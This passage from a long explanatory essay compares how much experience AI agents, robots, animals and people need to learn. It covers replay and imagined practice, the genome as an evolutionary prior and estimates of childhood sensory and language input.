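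The 26 games in Atari 100k do not include Montezuma's Revenge because, as Feigenbaum and colleagues note, the selection leaves out games that need advanced exploration or memory. A score above 1 is therefore evidence of fast learning only in games where ordinary play already brings rewards. Games whose rules the player has to discover, such as those on which *Reason to Play* tested EfficientZero V2, are more demanding.

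### When real practice is expensive

Replay and imagination are most valuable where a simulator can't supply endless practice, and robots are the clearest case. Wang and colleagues mention a controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of many shapes. Robots have also learned simpler skills from very little practice. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu and colleagues used the Dreamer algorithm to train a four-legged robot that started on its back. It learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, with no simulator or demonstrations. When the researchers then pushed it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get back up. The same year, Laura Smith, Ilya Kostrikov and Sergey Levine got a similar robot walking in 20 minutes with a model-free method that relied heavily on replay.

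These robots had other kinds of help. Engineers wrote reward formulas that favoured an upright body and forward motion, and low-level controllers turned the network's outputs into smooth joint movements. Learning precise manipulation quickly has taken more help. Jianlan Luo and colleagues reported in 2024 that robot arms took one to two and a half hours to learn tasks such as fitting computer parts, but the training began with human demonstrations and a pretrained vision network, and a person corrected the robot during practice.

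Language-model agents can replay their experience too. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) let an agent attempt a task several times with the record of its earlier attempts in its input. The agent improves through in-context learning, which leaves its weights unchanged, so the gain disappears when the record is removed. To make the gain last, they gave one copy of the model the whole record and had it choose again what to do at each point. They then trained a second copy to make the same choices without the record.

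This took no further contact with the environment. On 749 programming tasks, the success rate without the record rose from 5.3% to 51.4%. Training directly on the recorded attempts raised it only to 8.0%, so the gain depended mostly on how the agent used the experience. A standard reinforcement learning method reached 17.7% with 9.6 times as many samples, counting each complete attempt as one sample. Gou and colleagues tested the agent on the same tasks it had practised, so its success rate shows how well it retained what it had learned and is weaker evidence of how it would do on new tasks.

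### What a resting rat replays

Rodents also replay recent experience. Many cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, fire mainly when the animal is in one particular place, so they fire in a fixed order as it runs along a track. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported in 1994 that cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. Later recordings showed whole sequences being replayed, with a run of several seconds compressed into a fraction of a second. In 2006 David Foster and Wilson found that awake rats replay a run in reverse when they pause at the end of it. Reverse order would be efficient for a reinforcement learning agent, because a single backward pass can use a reward to update the value estimates for every earlier step, including the first.

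Replay is well established, and there is good evidence that the brief bursts of activity containing it matter for learning. Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues (2009) used electrical pulses to cut these bursts short while rats rested after training, and the rats learned a maze more slowly than others that got the same pulses slightly later. But a pulse disrupts everything in the burst, so the experiment cannot show that the replayed sequence itself aided learning.

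The claim that the brain uses replay to update values, as DQN does, is an inference, and replay may serve other purposes. Brad Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) found sequences that ran ahead along the path a rat was about to take to a goal, which looks like planning. Anna Gillespie and colleagues (2021) found that replay matched past experiences better than upcoming choices, which looks more like maintaining memories. Nobody knows how often a mouse replays a given run or how much it learns each time, so there is no measured replay ratio for animals to compare with BBF's 256 passes. Burke and colleagues' experiment with distracting tones is also evidence against at least one simple version of the idea.

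### Whether imagined practice counts

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, played about 40 million games against itself. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on AI safety and neuroscience, imagines a later version that needs only 100 games with an outside simulator to learn the rules and simulates the rest internally. He argues that the 40 million still matters for understanding such a system. He adds that people who play chess in their heads or relive yesterday aren't attending to their senses at the time, so human replay takes the place of new experience, whereas an agent's replay adds to it. He accepts that replay and simulated play are useful to an engineer with plenty of computing power and little data, but thinks they are largely irrelevant when comparing people with current AI.

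The reply in the LessWrong post is that real interaction is often the scarce resource. On this view, a sample-efficient learner should learn a lot from a few real steps, and brains probably do something similar. One commenter suggested that people run unconscious simulations much faster than real time, so their hours of experience would also understate their practice. Byrnes finds this implausible. Hippocampal replay does run faster than real time, but that alone doesn't show how much practice it provides.

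The two sides are mostly answering different questions. For judging a learning algorithm, Byrnes has the better argument, and replays should count. BBF's 100,000 steps at 256 passes each come to 25.6 million replayed steps, or about 470 hours of play. DQN's 50 million steps at eight passes each come to about 7,400 hours. Since the two agents reach about the same level, BBF is still the better learner, but by a factor of 16 instead of 500, and its larger network does more computing on every pass. A human tester's two hours of practice are close to BBF's 111 minutes of play without replays, but far less than its 470 hours with them.

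The cost of teaching one more skill depends only on the interaction with the environment that someone has to pay for. A robot that practises overnight in its own world model does not wear out its joints, and the 9.6-fold saving that Gou and colleagues report is real regardless of what the agent computed between interactions.

A forecast of when AI will reach some level needs counts of both real experience and replayed or imagined experience, because it depends on which resource runs out first. AlphaZero, like AlphaGo, had a perfect simulator that took little compute to run. When a world model has to be learned from data, as with Dreamer 4, imagined practice is only as good as the real experience used to train the model, which someone has to collect first.

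## What evolution supplies

The animal's sample count does not yet include a number for whatever evolution supplied. Some people think this contribution settles the comparison. They argue that evolution optimised animals over a vast amount of experience and that the genome stores the result, much as a pretrained network's weights store what it learned from a large body of general data before training on its task. In their view, evolution's experience belongs in the animal's sample count, and DQN's 38 days of play look modest beside it.

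Treating evolution as a source of prior experience is sound. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, describes evolution as a slow kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring. He estimates that it has drawn on quadrillions of lives over hundreds of millions of years. The comparison with pretrained weights is weaker, because the genome has little room to store weights.

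### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes two bits to record, so the whole genome comes to about 775 megabytes. (*The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website that rejects the comparison with pretraining, gives three gigabytes, but that allows a whole byte for each pair.) Only 1 to 2% of the genome, or 8 to 16 megabytes, codes for proteins. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) reports that less than 15% of the genome, or at most about 116 megabytes, is under detectable selection. Those instructions cover the liver, the bones and the rest of the body as well as the brain.

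Zador compares this capacity with what a full list of the brain's connections would need. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least a thousand synapses each, so about 10¹⁴ synapses. Naming the neuron at the far end of a synapse takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so the list needs

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 460 terabytes, before it gives the strength of a single connection. That is roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, which has one bit for every 16,000 synapses. Pretrained AI models are also far too big to fit. The essay puts the largest at roughly five trillion parameters, which take up terabytes.

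A very small animal could inherit something very like trained weights. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a complete table of which neuron connects to which has about 91,000 entries. Its genome holds some 200 million bits, enough to store the table two thousand times over, and the wiring is nearly the same in every worm of an inbred strain. A mouse could not inherit its wiring this way, because it has about 70 million neurons, and even at a thousand synapses each, a list of its connections would be a few hundred times too long for its genome.

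### Squeezing a network through a genome

A genome too small to list the brain's connections can still hold rules for making them. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" fits in one line and produces a grid of any size. Zador calls this limit on what the genome can pass on the genomic bottleneck, and he suspects that it helps because short rules capture only regularities and leave out details that would be useless to the next generation. He points out that our genome could have been much larger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times its size.

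In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), Zador and his colleagues then tested how much ability survives such a bottleneck. A large network stood for the brain and did the task, and a much smaller one stood for the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a tag, a short string of binary digits. Given the tags of two neurons, the small network returned the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair built the whole large network.

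Shuvaev and colleagues trained the large network briefly on the task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and rebuilt the large network from the small one. For handwritten digits, they repeated this cycle 500 times. They then measured how well a newly rebuilt network performed before any training of its own.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Performance at "birth" | After full training |
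|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,000 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
| The same | 636,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting small photographs into ten classes | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| The Atari game BeamRider | 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | Nearly the trained level | – |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | – | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained level | – |

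A network with random weights gets about 10% on the first three rows, so a genome hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the network can still carry real skill. The human genome is too small to hold a literal copy of the brain's weights, but its size does not rule out inherited abilities.

On the same task, the inherited skill gave only a head start. In the photograph experiment, the compressed network improved at the same pace as an ordinary network that had already reached its score. Results on new tasks were mixed. A genome made for digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. A genome made for photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, which was as good as copying all the weights. A simulated cheetah trained without compression often learned to tumble or slide on its back, which scored well but failed when the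 researchers raised gravity by half. The cheetah trained with compression ran normally and adapted to the higher gravity much faster.

The experiment is weaker evidence about real brains. Its highest compression was about 3,500-fold, while the human brain would need 600,000-fold. Shuvaev and colleagues note that the smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks might compress much further, but how much skill would survive is unknown. The networks also had many redundant weights, since engineers can often delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss. And the method writes what the large network learned back into the genome, which the researchers acknowledge biological evolution does not do, so the experiment shows what a short genome can hold but not whether natural selection would find it.

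### Abilities present from birth

Many animals are competent long before they have had time to learn much. A colt walks within hours, and a spider hunts from birth. Two better-studied cases show what an animal can inherit.

Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows. The oldfield mouse makes a long entrance tunnel and adds an escape tunnel, while the deer mouse digs a short, simple burrow. Zador cites experiments in which young raised by mothers of another species grew up to dig like their biological parents. Hopi Hoekstra's group crossed the two species and in 2013 traced the length of the entrance tunnel to about three regions of the genome and the escape tunnel to a single one. A fairly elaborate difference in behaviour can therefore depend on a few inherited changes.

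Evolution also supplies the place cells of the hippocampus, whose activity rats replay while they rest. In 2010 Rosamund Langston and colleagues recorded from rat pups on their first trips out of the nest, and the pups already had cells that fired in particular places. The map these cells form became more stable over the following weeks. An animal is born with the tendency to form such a map, but it has to learn what goes on it, and it makes a new one in every new environment. This inborn tendency probably helps explain how the thirsty mice in Rosenberg and colleagues' maze found their way after about ten rewards.

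Zador also argues that evolution should favour inherited skills. Suppose animals of one species have 98% of their adult ability at birth, while animals of another have 50% and need a month to reach adult ability. If the adults of both species are equally capable, the first species will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month. Learning is an advantage when it makes the adults more capable or when the world changes too fast for the genome to adapt. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

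### Inheriting what to want

The genome could also specify what the animal should learn. In *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Adam Marblestone, who used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, told Patel that researchers have neglected the signals that train the brain. Machine learning tends to use a simple training goal, such as predicting the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution built many specific goals, for different parts of the brain and different stages of development, and he compares them to lines of Python code. A thousand lines of code take up perhaps a hundred kilobytes, and the genome could hold thousands of times that much.

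Marblestone's account draws on the work of Steven Byrnes, the researcher who disputed how to count imagined practice. It divides the brain into a learning part, mainly the cortex, and a steering part, mostly deeper regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, which holds inherited reactions. In Marblestone's example of a spider, the steering part uses its own crude vision to make a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards the body. The flinch counts as a bad outcome, and another part of the brain learns to predict flinches from everything the cortex knows. Later the word "spider" is enough to cause alarm, although the word did not exist when the reaction evolved. In this way, a short inherited rule can become linked to ideas that the animal learns during its life.

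Marblestone cites surveys of cell types in the mouse brain, which find many more specialised kinds in the steering regions than in the cortex, as one would expect if most of the genome's instructions went into building those regions. He also points out that only a small number of genes separate people from chimpanzees, which is consistent with evolution having enlarged an existing cortex and adjusted the rewards. Neither is strong evidence for this view in particular. Specialised cells could do many jobs besides generating rewards, and Marblestone presents the idea as a hunch.

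Some rewards are clearly inherited, though. *Neuro-evolutionary Frameworks for Generalized Learning Agents* (Karimpanal, 2020) lists hunger, thirst and pain as states that animals are born to escape, and warmth as one they are born to seek. Such rewards help with almost anything an animal later learns. A mouse in a conditioning experiment, for example, does not have to learn that sugar water is worth having. The reward formulas that engineers wrote for the walking robots gave the robots a similar advantage. If Marblestone is right, the closest machine equivalent of the genome is the reward formula and the training code, and the animal still has to learn most of its "weights" after birth.

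### Slow loops that make fast loops

Unlike an inherited skill, an inherited learning process could reduce the samples an animal needs even for tasks its ancestors never met. Zador describes an outer loop, in which evolution shapes the learner over generations, and a nested inner loop, in which the learner learns during its life.

Duan and colleagues built such a pair of loops for artificial agents in 2016. Their outer loop was an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which slowly adjusted a network's weights over a long series of small random problems. The network's internal state carried information from step to step through all the attempts at one problem, and the researchers cleared it before the next. To score well, the network had to use its early results on each problem to make better choices later. The weights stayed fixed during the test, so whatever the network learned about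 a new problem was in its internal state.

One family of problems was a row of slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. With 50 machines and only ten pulls, the trained network won 6.8 times on average, against 6.6 for the best human-designed method and 5.1 for random play. With 500 pulls it won 439 times, fewer than the 464 of the Gittins index, a classic method for such problems. Similarly, on randomly generated problems with ten situations and five actions, the network beat the other methods with ten attempts but fell behind by the hundredth.

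So the outer loop produced a learner that was strongest when samples were scarce. Duan and colleagues think it learned to settle on a good option early because it had no time to study every alternative. It had practised on problems from the same family, the kind of preparation evolution would give an animal whose surroundings resemble those of its ancestors.

Natural selection can serve as the outer loop. Karimpanal gives the example of prey animals that can learn to avoid a predator. Those that learn sooner are more likely to survive and breed, so the time needed to learn shrinks over the generations until the behaviour is practically an instinct. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. It doesn't require offspring to inherit what their parents learned, because selection favours the animals born closest to having the skill.

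Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated the effect with small networks. Each network in a population trained briefly, and those that then did best became parents. Their children inherited the weights the parents had before training, with some random changes. One task was to learn facts about objects, such as that a canary can fly. An unevolved network needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach the target, while one evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Before training, though, the evolved networks did no better than unevolved ones. On a second task, balancing a pole, they kept it up for about five of a possible 1,000 time steps, also before training.

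If the population stayed at 100 networks, with 100 passes each per generation, the outer loop used 40 million passes to save each later learner about 1,450. The total saving would match the passes used only after about 27,600 learners. Evolution can make up for a long search because a species has a great many members, each of which needs to learn.

The reviewers at eLife, which published the study, called it useful but its evidence incomplete. One objected that the children inherit a full set of weights, which no mammal's genome could hold. The same reviewer asked for a control in which networks train briefly, receive random changes and train again, without selection, because it is unclear how much selection contributes. The other reviewer pointed out that earlier researchers had built very similar algorithms, and that the result may depend heavily on settings such as the length of training.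 Each generation trained for 100 passes, and the final networks needed only 148 to reach the target.

Midler and Vazquez selected and tested their networks on the same task, so their result shows that selection can prepare a learner for one particular task. Duan and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for a general gain in learning speed, because they tested their agent on new problems, although of a familiar kind.

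### How fast selection can add information

The genome's size limits how much information evolution can store, and there is a separate limit on how fast evolution can add it. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates Worden's 1995 result that selection typically adds a small fraction of a bit per generation to the genetic information behind a given part of the organism. The forum post *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* illustrates the basic idea with two parents who have 16 young, of which only two survive. Selection has picked one in eight, which is worth at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. On Worden's account, the speed limit applies to the whole species, and having many couples does not raise it.

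The physicist David MacKay made a much higher estimate in 1999. Sexual reproduction can combine useful mutations from different individuals in one descendant, so selection can work on many parts of the genome at once. He estimated that the number of bits a sexual species can gain per generation is on the order of the square root of its genome's length in bits, while an asexual species gains about one bit.

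Hledík and colleagues derived a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection moves a population from where chance alone would have taken it. If selection fixes a particular letter at n places in the genome, it has added 2n bits. The gain per generation then satisfies

gain ≤ k × N × C,

where N is the population size, C is a measure in bits of how much fitness varies between individuals, and k is 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 if there is only one. With N = 10,000, k = 2 and C = 0.03, selection could add up to 600 bits per generation. A million generations would then add 600 million bits, or 75 megabytes, a tenth of the human genome. The researchers think this is unlikely to have happened, because strong selection uses up variation in fitness inefficiently and changing conditions undo earlier gains.

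The older limits were lower by about a factor of N because they assumed strong selection in a population unaffected by chance. Weak selection on many places in the genome at once is far more efficient. In one of Hledík and colleagues' simulations, 1,000 places each held less than a tenth of a bit, but together they held 88 bits with very little selection. The 15% figure may therefore understate how much of the genome matters, because stretches with no detectable selection could together hold a good deal of information.

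These rates give a rough idea of how much information evolution could have added to the human brain since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, perhaps 240,000 generations ago. The total is three kilobytes at a tenth of a bit per generation, in line with Worden, and 18 megabytes at 600 bits per generation. Even the larger amount would be enough to specify the targets of only about four million of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, though it is plenty for wiring rules and rewards.

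### The engineers' outer loop

Machine learning also has an outer loop, comparable to evolution. Before the training run whose samples are counted, engineers choose the agent's architecture, learning rate and dozens of other settings, mostly by trying versions and keeping the ones that work. Zador suggests that the usual training of a network combines the roles of evolution and learning, and could be called "supervised evolution". On that view, a network that starts from random weights must develop through training what an animal inherits from its ancestors.

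DQN also starts with some structure that derives indirectly from evolution. It processes the screen with a convolutional network, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the image and the same weights are used for every patch, so the network does not have to learn to recognize an object separately in each position. Engineers based this design partly on studies of the visual cortex.

Mnih and colleagues did not report how much play their search for settings took. If they had tried 100 combinations on each of the five games they used for the search, with a full 38-day run every time, the search would have taken about 52 years of play. Duan and colleagues tuned the competing methods in their comparison with a separate search for every experimental setting, and the reported totals also exclude those searches.

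Researchers also search for good designs across papers. They have tested agents on the same Atari games for more than a decade and built on the designs that scored well, so later agents inherit choices that suit Atari. This is why it mattered that Schwarzer and colleagues also ran BBF on 29 games outside the usual 26. Researchers often pass on only a short description of a design, comparable to a genome, made up of some code and a list of settings. Pretraining has no such bottleneck, because the developer passes on all the weights.

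### Three ways to count

A researcher counting the samples an animal needs to learn can leave out evolution, include it as the length of the genetic instructions it produced, or include all the experience it used. The same options apply to the engineers' search behind a deep reinforcement learning agent.

| Way of counting | A human player | DQN on one game | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
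| As nothing | 0 | 0 | What does it cost to teach this learner one more skill? |
| Length of the instructions | At most 775 megabytes, probably much less | The code and settings, presumably well under a megabyte | How much did each learner have built in? |
| All experience consumed | Quadrillions of lives | All play used in designing it, which nobody recorded | What would it take to produce such a learner from nothing? |

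Leaving evolution out of the count is right when the learner already exists, for the same reason that the tester's childhood can be left out. A developer who downloads a finished agent likewise does not have to repeat the search for its settings.

The length of the instructions each learner starts with is the best measure for comparing learning algorithms, since it shows how much each was given at the start. But length indicates little about how useful the instructions are for learning. A single inherited rule that makes sugar water pleasant might save a mouse thousands of trials, while megabytes of instructions for building a liver save none. Nobody can convert bits of genome into trials either, so a comparison has to report the length and the sample count separately.

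Counting all of evolution's experience makes sense for questions about the whole process that produced a learner, and some forecasters have used the computation behind evolution as a reference point for estimating when AI might reach human level. But adding that experience to one animal's sample count is misleading. If 10¹⁵ lives produced a genome of at most 6.2 billion bits, that is over 160,000 lives per bit. Much of that selection concerned disease, digestion and other things irrelevant to learning a video game. An engineer could also find similar instructions with far less experience, by copying what biology found or by using gradients, which evolution lacks and which show how to change each weight. Evolution also produced the engineers who built DQN, so if it is added to the animal's count, it should be added to DQN's as well.

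## What earlier life supplies

The two hours of practice on the human side of the Atari comparison leave out everything the tester had learned before. A 20-year-old who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for

20 × 365 × 16 ≈ 117,000 hours.

DQN had about 930 hours of play and no earlier experience. That is 460 times as much play as the person had, but if every waking hour of the person's life counts as experience, the person had 126 times as much experience as DQN.

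Counting every hour of the person's earlier life overstates their relevant experience, since most of those hours taught nothing about hopping across ice floes. But if even 0.8% of them were relevant, or about 920 hours, the person had as much experience as the agent. Somebody who plays games for a living has probably spent longer than that on video games alone.

Counting a whole childhood toward one game is also odd, since every later skill draws on it too. Dividing the 117,000 hours among the 49 games that DQN learned separately gives about 2,400 hours a game, still more than twice DQN's practice on each. Dividing them among more than about 126 skills of similar difficulty gives less than DQN's practice, so the person again needs less experience. Anyone who adds earlier life to the count therefore also has to say how many tasks share it, and few comparisons do.

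### Monkeys that learned how to learn

This arithmetic assumes that earlier experience makes later learning faster. The psychologist Harry Harlow published measurements of this effect in monkeys in 1949. In each problem, a monkey chose between two objects that differed in features such as colour and shape. The food was always under the same object, whichever side it was on. The monkey could only guess on the first trial, so its choices on the second trial show how much it had learned from one sample.

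Eight monkeys worked through 344 such problems, each with a new pair of objects. On the first few problems they improved slowly, and their second choice was little better than a guess. On the last few dozen, they chose correctly on about 97% of second trials. They had learned to stay with an object that had food under it and otherwise switch, a rule that works for any pair.

A researcher who tested these monkeys only on a late problem would report that they learn from one trial. That count would leave out 50 trials on each of the first 32 problems, six on each of the next 200 and about nine on each of the rest, or roughly 3,800 in all. Harlow's monkeys did both their slow and their fast learning within a single lifetime. The networks that Duan and colleagues trained on slot-machine problems also learned new problems quickly because they had trained on many earlier ones.

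Harlow's result also shows that some kinds of earlier experience help much more than others. The monkeys had been awake for thousands of hours before the experiment without learning the rule, but they learned it from a few thousand trials of the right kind.

### Sixteen years before the first driving lesson

Driving is a common example of the gap. *The data black hole at the center of AI* says a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. It argues that even if the previous 16 years of life count as training, the total is still three to four orders of magnitude less than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving systems.

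By 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion with the company's driver-assistance software switched on. At 30 miles an hour, that is 6.7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla, or about 330,000 and 17 million times a 16-year-old's 20 hours of practice. But a 16-year-old has also been awake for about 90,000 hours. Including those hours lowers the ratios to about 74 for Waymo and 3,700 for Tesla, so the essay's figure fits Tesla's fleet but is far too high for Waymo's.

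As with the tester, the answer depends on which hours count. If the teenager learned about driving for only an hour a day in the passenger seat, the earlier experience falls to 5,840 hours, and Waymo's ratio rises to about 1,100 to 1.

The machine's sample count is at least as uncertain, because not all fleet miles are training data. Fleets log much of their mileage after their software can already drive, and a company has no reason to train on millions of hours of uneventful motorway driving. But Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which the 200 million figure doesn't include.

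The two practice totals also end at different levels of skill. A teenager with 20 hours of practice is a beginner, and new drivers crash far more often than experienced ones. A company wants its self-driving cars to be safer than an average driver, and it has to prove that they are. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. That is more than Waymo had driven by 2026. Much of the mileage therefore serves as evidence of safety, which a teenager doesn't have to supply.

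### How many bits a childhood contains

Hours of childhood and pages of text are hard to compare, so many people convert both to bits. This works fairly well for text, but the result for a childhood varies by a factor of 100 million, depending on where along the path from eye to action one measures.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) worked out both ends of this range. The six million cone cells in one human eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, and Zheng and Meister use a round figure of one billion for all the senses combined. They measured behaviour by how many different outcomes a person can choose between in a given time. An expert typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Someone who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded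 takes in about 65 bits during 5.5 seconds of inspection, or roughly 12 bits a second. Most of the other activities they surveyed, from StarCraft to memorising cards, fall between 5 and 50 bits a second.

The signals that travel from the eye to the brain fall between these extremes. *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006) compares the output of the human retina to an Ethernet connection. Live Science gives the figures behind the comparison. The 100,000 output cells of a guinea pig's retina send about 875,000 bits a second, and the human retina has about ten times as many, which makes roughly 10 million bits a second. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's own background activity, estimates that only a million bits a second leave the retina and that 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives the signal.

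A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds, allowing for the longer sleep of small children.

| Where one measures | Bits a second | Total by age 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Intake of the senses | 1,000,000,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ bits (25 petabytes) |
| Output of the retina | 10,000,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ bits (250 terabytes) |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10,000 | 2 × 10¹² bits (250 gigabytes) |
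| Behaviour | 10 | 2 × 10⁹ bits (250 megabytes) |

The last total would fit into the human genome three times over.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, made the best-known use of such numbers. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) sets out the calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. LeCun concluded that text contains too little information to learn how the world works from it.

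The retina's measured output is closer to 10 bits a second per fibre than 10 bytes, so the estimate was about eight times too high. By 2026, LeCun had a different comparison. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he told an audience in Paris that all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes and that a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through vision. On LeCun's own numbers, the child's advantage in raw data has therefore fallen from 50-fold to nothing. The measured retinal rate gives a similar total for the child, 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes for two eyes over 16,000 hours, but the two eyes see mostly the same things, so the amount of distinct information is smaller.

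Zheng and Meister would put the child far behind. They argue that people never absorb more than about 10 bits a second, so that somebody who learned at that rate day and night for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. They take up the objection that the brain might learn far more without our noticing, using a classic experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex reorganised to suit a world in which lines run within about 20 degrees of vertical. Narrowing the range from 180 degrees to 40 is worth

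log₂(180 / 40) ≈ 2 bits.

On their account, then, months of looking taught the kittens' visual cortex about two bits.

That may be right as a measure of what the kittens acquired, but a sample count measures the experience a learner used to acquire it. If a network needed a million pictures to learn that most lines are vertical, its count would include all million, however few bits it learned from them. Likewise, a language model's count includes every token (a word or a piece of one) it trained on, whether or not it learned anything from it. The retina's output is therefore the fairer counterpart to a text corpus. The 10-bit figure is also narrower than it seems. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it covers only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, and that much of the complexity of behaviour may lie in the body, in low-level control and in feedback from the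 senses.

The size of the text also depends on how it is measured. If each character holds about one bit of information, the internet's 10¹⁴ bytes of text compress to about 10¹⁴ bits. To be consistent, the child's video should be compressed too, since each moment of vision is also much like the next. Nobody has a reliable figure for how far a childhood of video would compress, so a comparison in bits can't show which learner had more experience.

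### Words heard and words read

Words are easier to count. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of words a person hears and reads.

| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a great deal | 60 million |
| 20-year-old who hears little and does not read | 30 million |
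| 20-year-old who hears a great deal and reads two or three books a week | 400 million |
| GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | 500 billion |
| Chinchilla, a language model from 2022 | 1 trillion |

The gap in language input is smallest between GPT-3 and the most avid reader, at about 1,000 to 1, and largest between Chinchilla and the five-year-old with the least input, at more than 150,000 to 1. The gap has widened since, because developers now train models on tens of trillions of tokens.

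Home recordings support Frank's bounds. For *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded video and audio in family homes for 12 to 14 hours a day during most of a child's first 1,000 days. In the eight homes analysed so far, the speech near the child came to between 6 and 27 million words, which is within the 3 to 33 million that Frank's bounds would give for the same period.

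The same numbers reached the press in August 2026. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) repeated Frank's statement to MIT Technology Review that toddlers start producing intelligible sentences after 10 to 30 million words, while training GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on 30 million words would produce a "nonsense generator".

Whether 30 million words are enough for a network depends on what one tests. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest for language models that train on 10 or 100 million words, mostly tests grammar and language understanding. Its organisers reported after the first round, in 2023, that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. These entries could tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one, but that is much less than holding a conversation or learning a new board game from an explanation, as a child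 can. Frank suspects that some of the gap comes from how people test, because tasks for children are simple and come with a lot of help.

Frank offers three explanations for the rest. One is inherited structure, which the genome has room to encode only as rules and rewards. Another is social input, since adults simplify what they say to children and respond to what children do. The third is that children hear words along with other sights, sounds and touch. A child who hears "cup" while reaching for one gets more information than a model trained on the same word in text. If this explanation is right, a word count leaves out most of what the child learned from.

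### People who see or hear nothing

If the volume of sensory data accounted for human ability, people who receive much less of it should be less able. The physiologist Manfred Zimmermann estimated in the 1980s that the eyes send the brain about 10 million bits a second, the skin 1 million and the ears 100,000. By these figures, a person blind from birth receives about a tenth of a sighted person's sensory input, and a deafblind person slightly less.

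*The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that blind and deaf people take in less sensory data but have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the billions of extra sensory tokens can't be what makes people smart. The essay cites no study for this, but research on blind children gives it some support. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a girl, blind from birth, who used the words "look" and "see". When they asked her to look up, she raised her hands, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads back. She had worked out a sensible meaning for a visual word without ever having seen anything.

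Evidence from deafblind people is harder to interpret. Helen Keller earned a degree and wrote books, but she could see and hear until she was 19 months old, which is long enough to learn a good deal. Fewer people are deafblind from birth, and the usual causes, such as rubella during pregnancy, often harm the brain as well. Poor outcomes in that group could therefore be due to brain damage rather than a lack of sensory data, and good outcomes are too rare and varied to prove that sensory data doesn't matter.

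Blind and deafblind people still have touch, movement and language. In *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, the psychologist Caroline Rowland stresses how much children learn by acting, as when they explore objects with their hands and mouths, crawl towards new toys or point at what interests them. Blind children do most of this too, apart from pointing. In the 1970s, Selma Fraiberg found that blind babies tended to start reaching for things and crawling later than sighted ones, which suggests that vision speeds up early learning even if a child can manage without it.

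Language seems to matter far more than its small share of sensory input would suggest. Rachel Mayberry and colleagues found in 2002 that deaf adults who had not been exposed to any language early in life, spoken or signed, did worse at both English and sign language than deaf adults who had. Language carries only a few dozen bits a second, yet missing it early had a lasting effect. Losing vision, which carries millions of bits a second, does comparatively little to general ability.

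This evidence counts heavily against using the volume of visual data to explain why people learn so fast, as LeCun's 2024 comparison did, but it is much weaker evidence against counting earlier life at all. A blind 20-year-old has been awake for the same 117,000 hours as a sighted one, acting on the world and talking with other people. Hours seem to be a better unit than bits for measuring this earlier experience, though still a crude one.

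### Giving networks an animal's or a child's input

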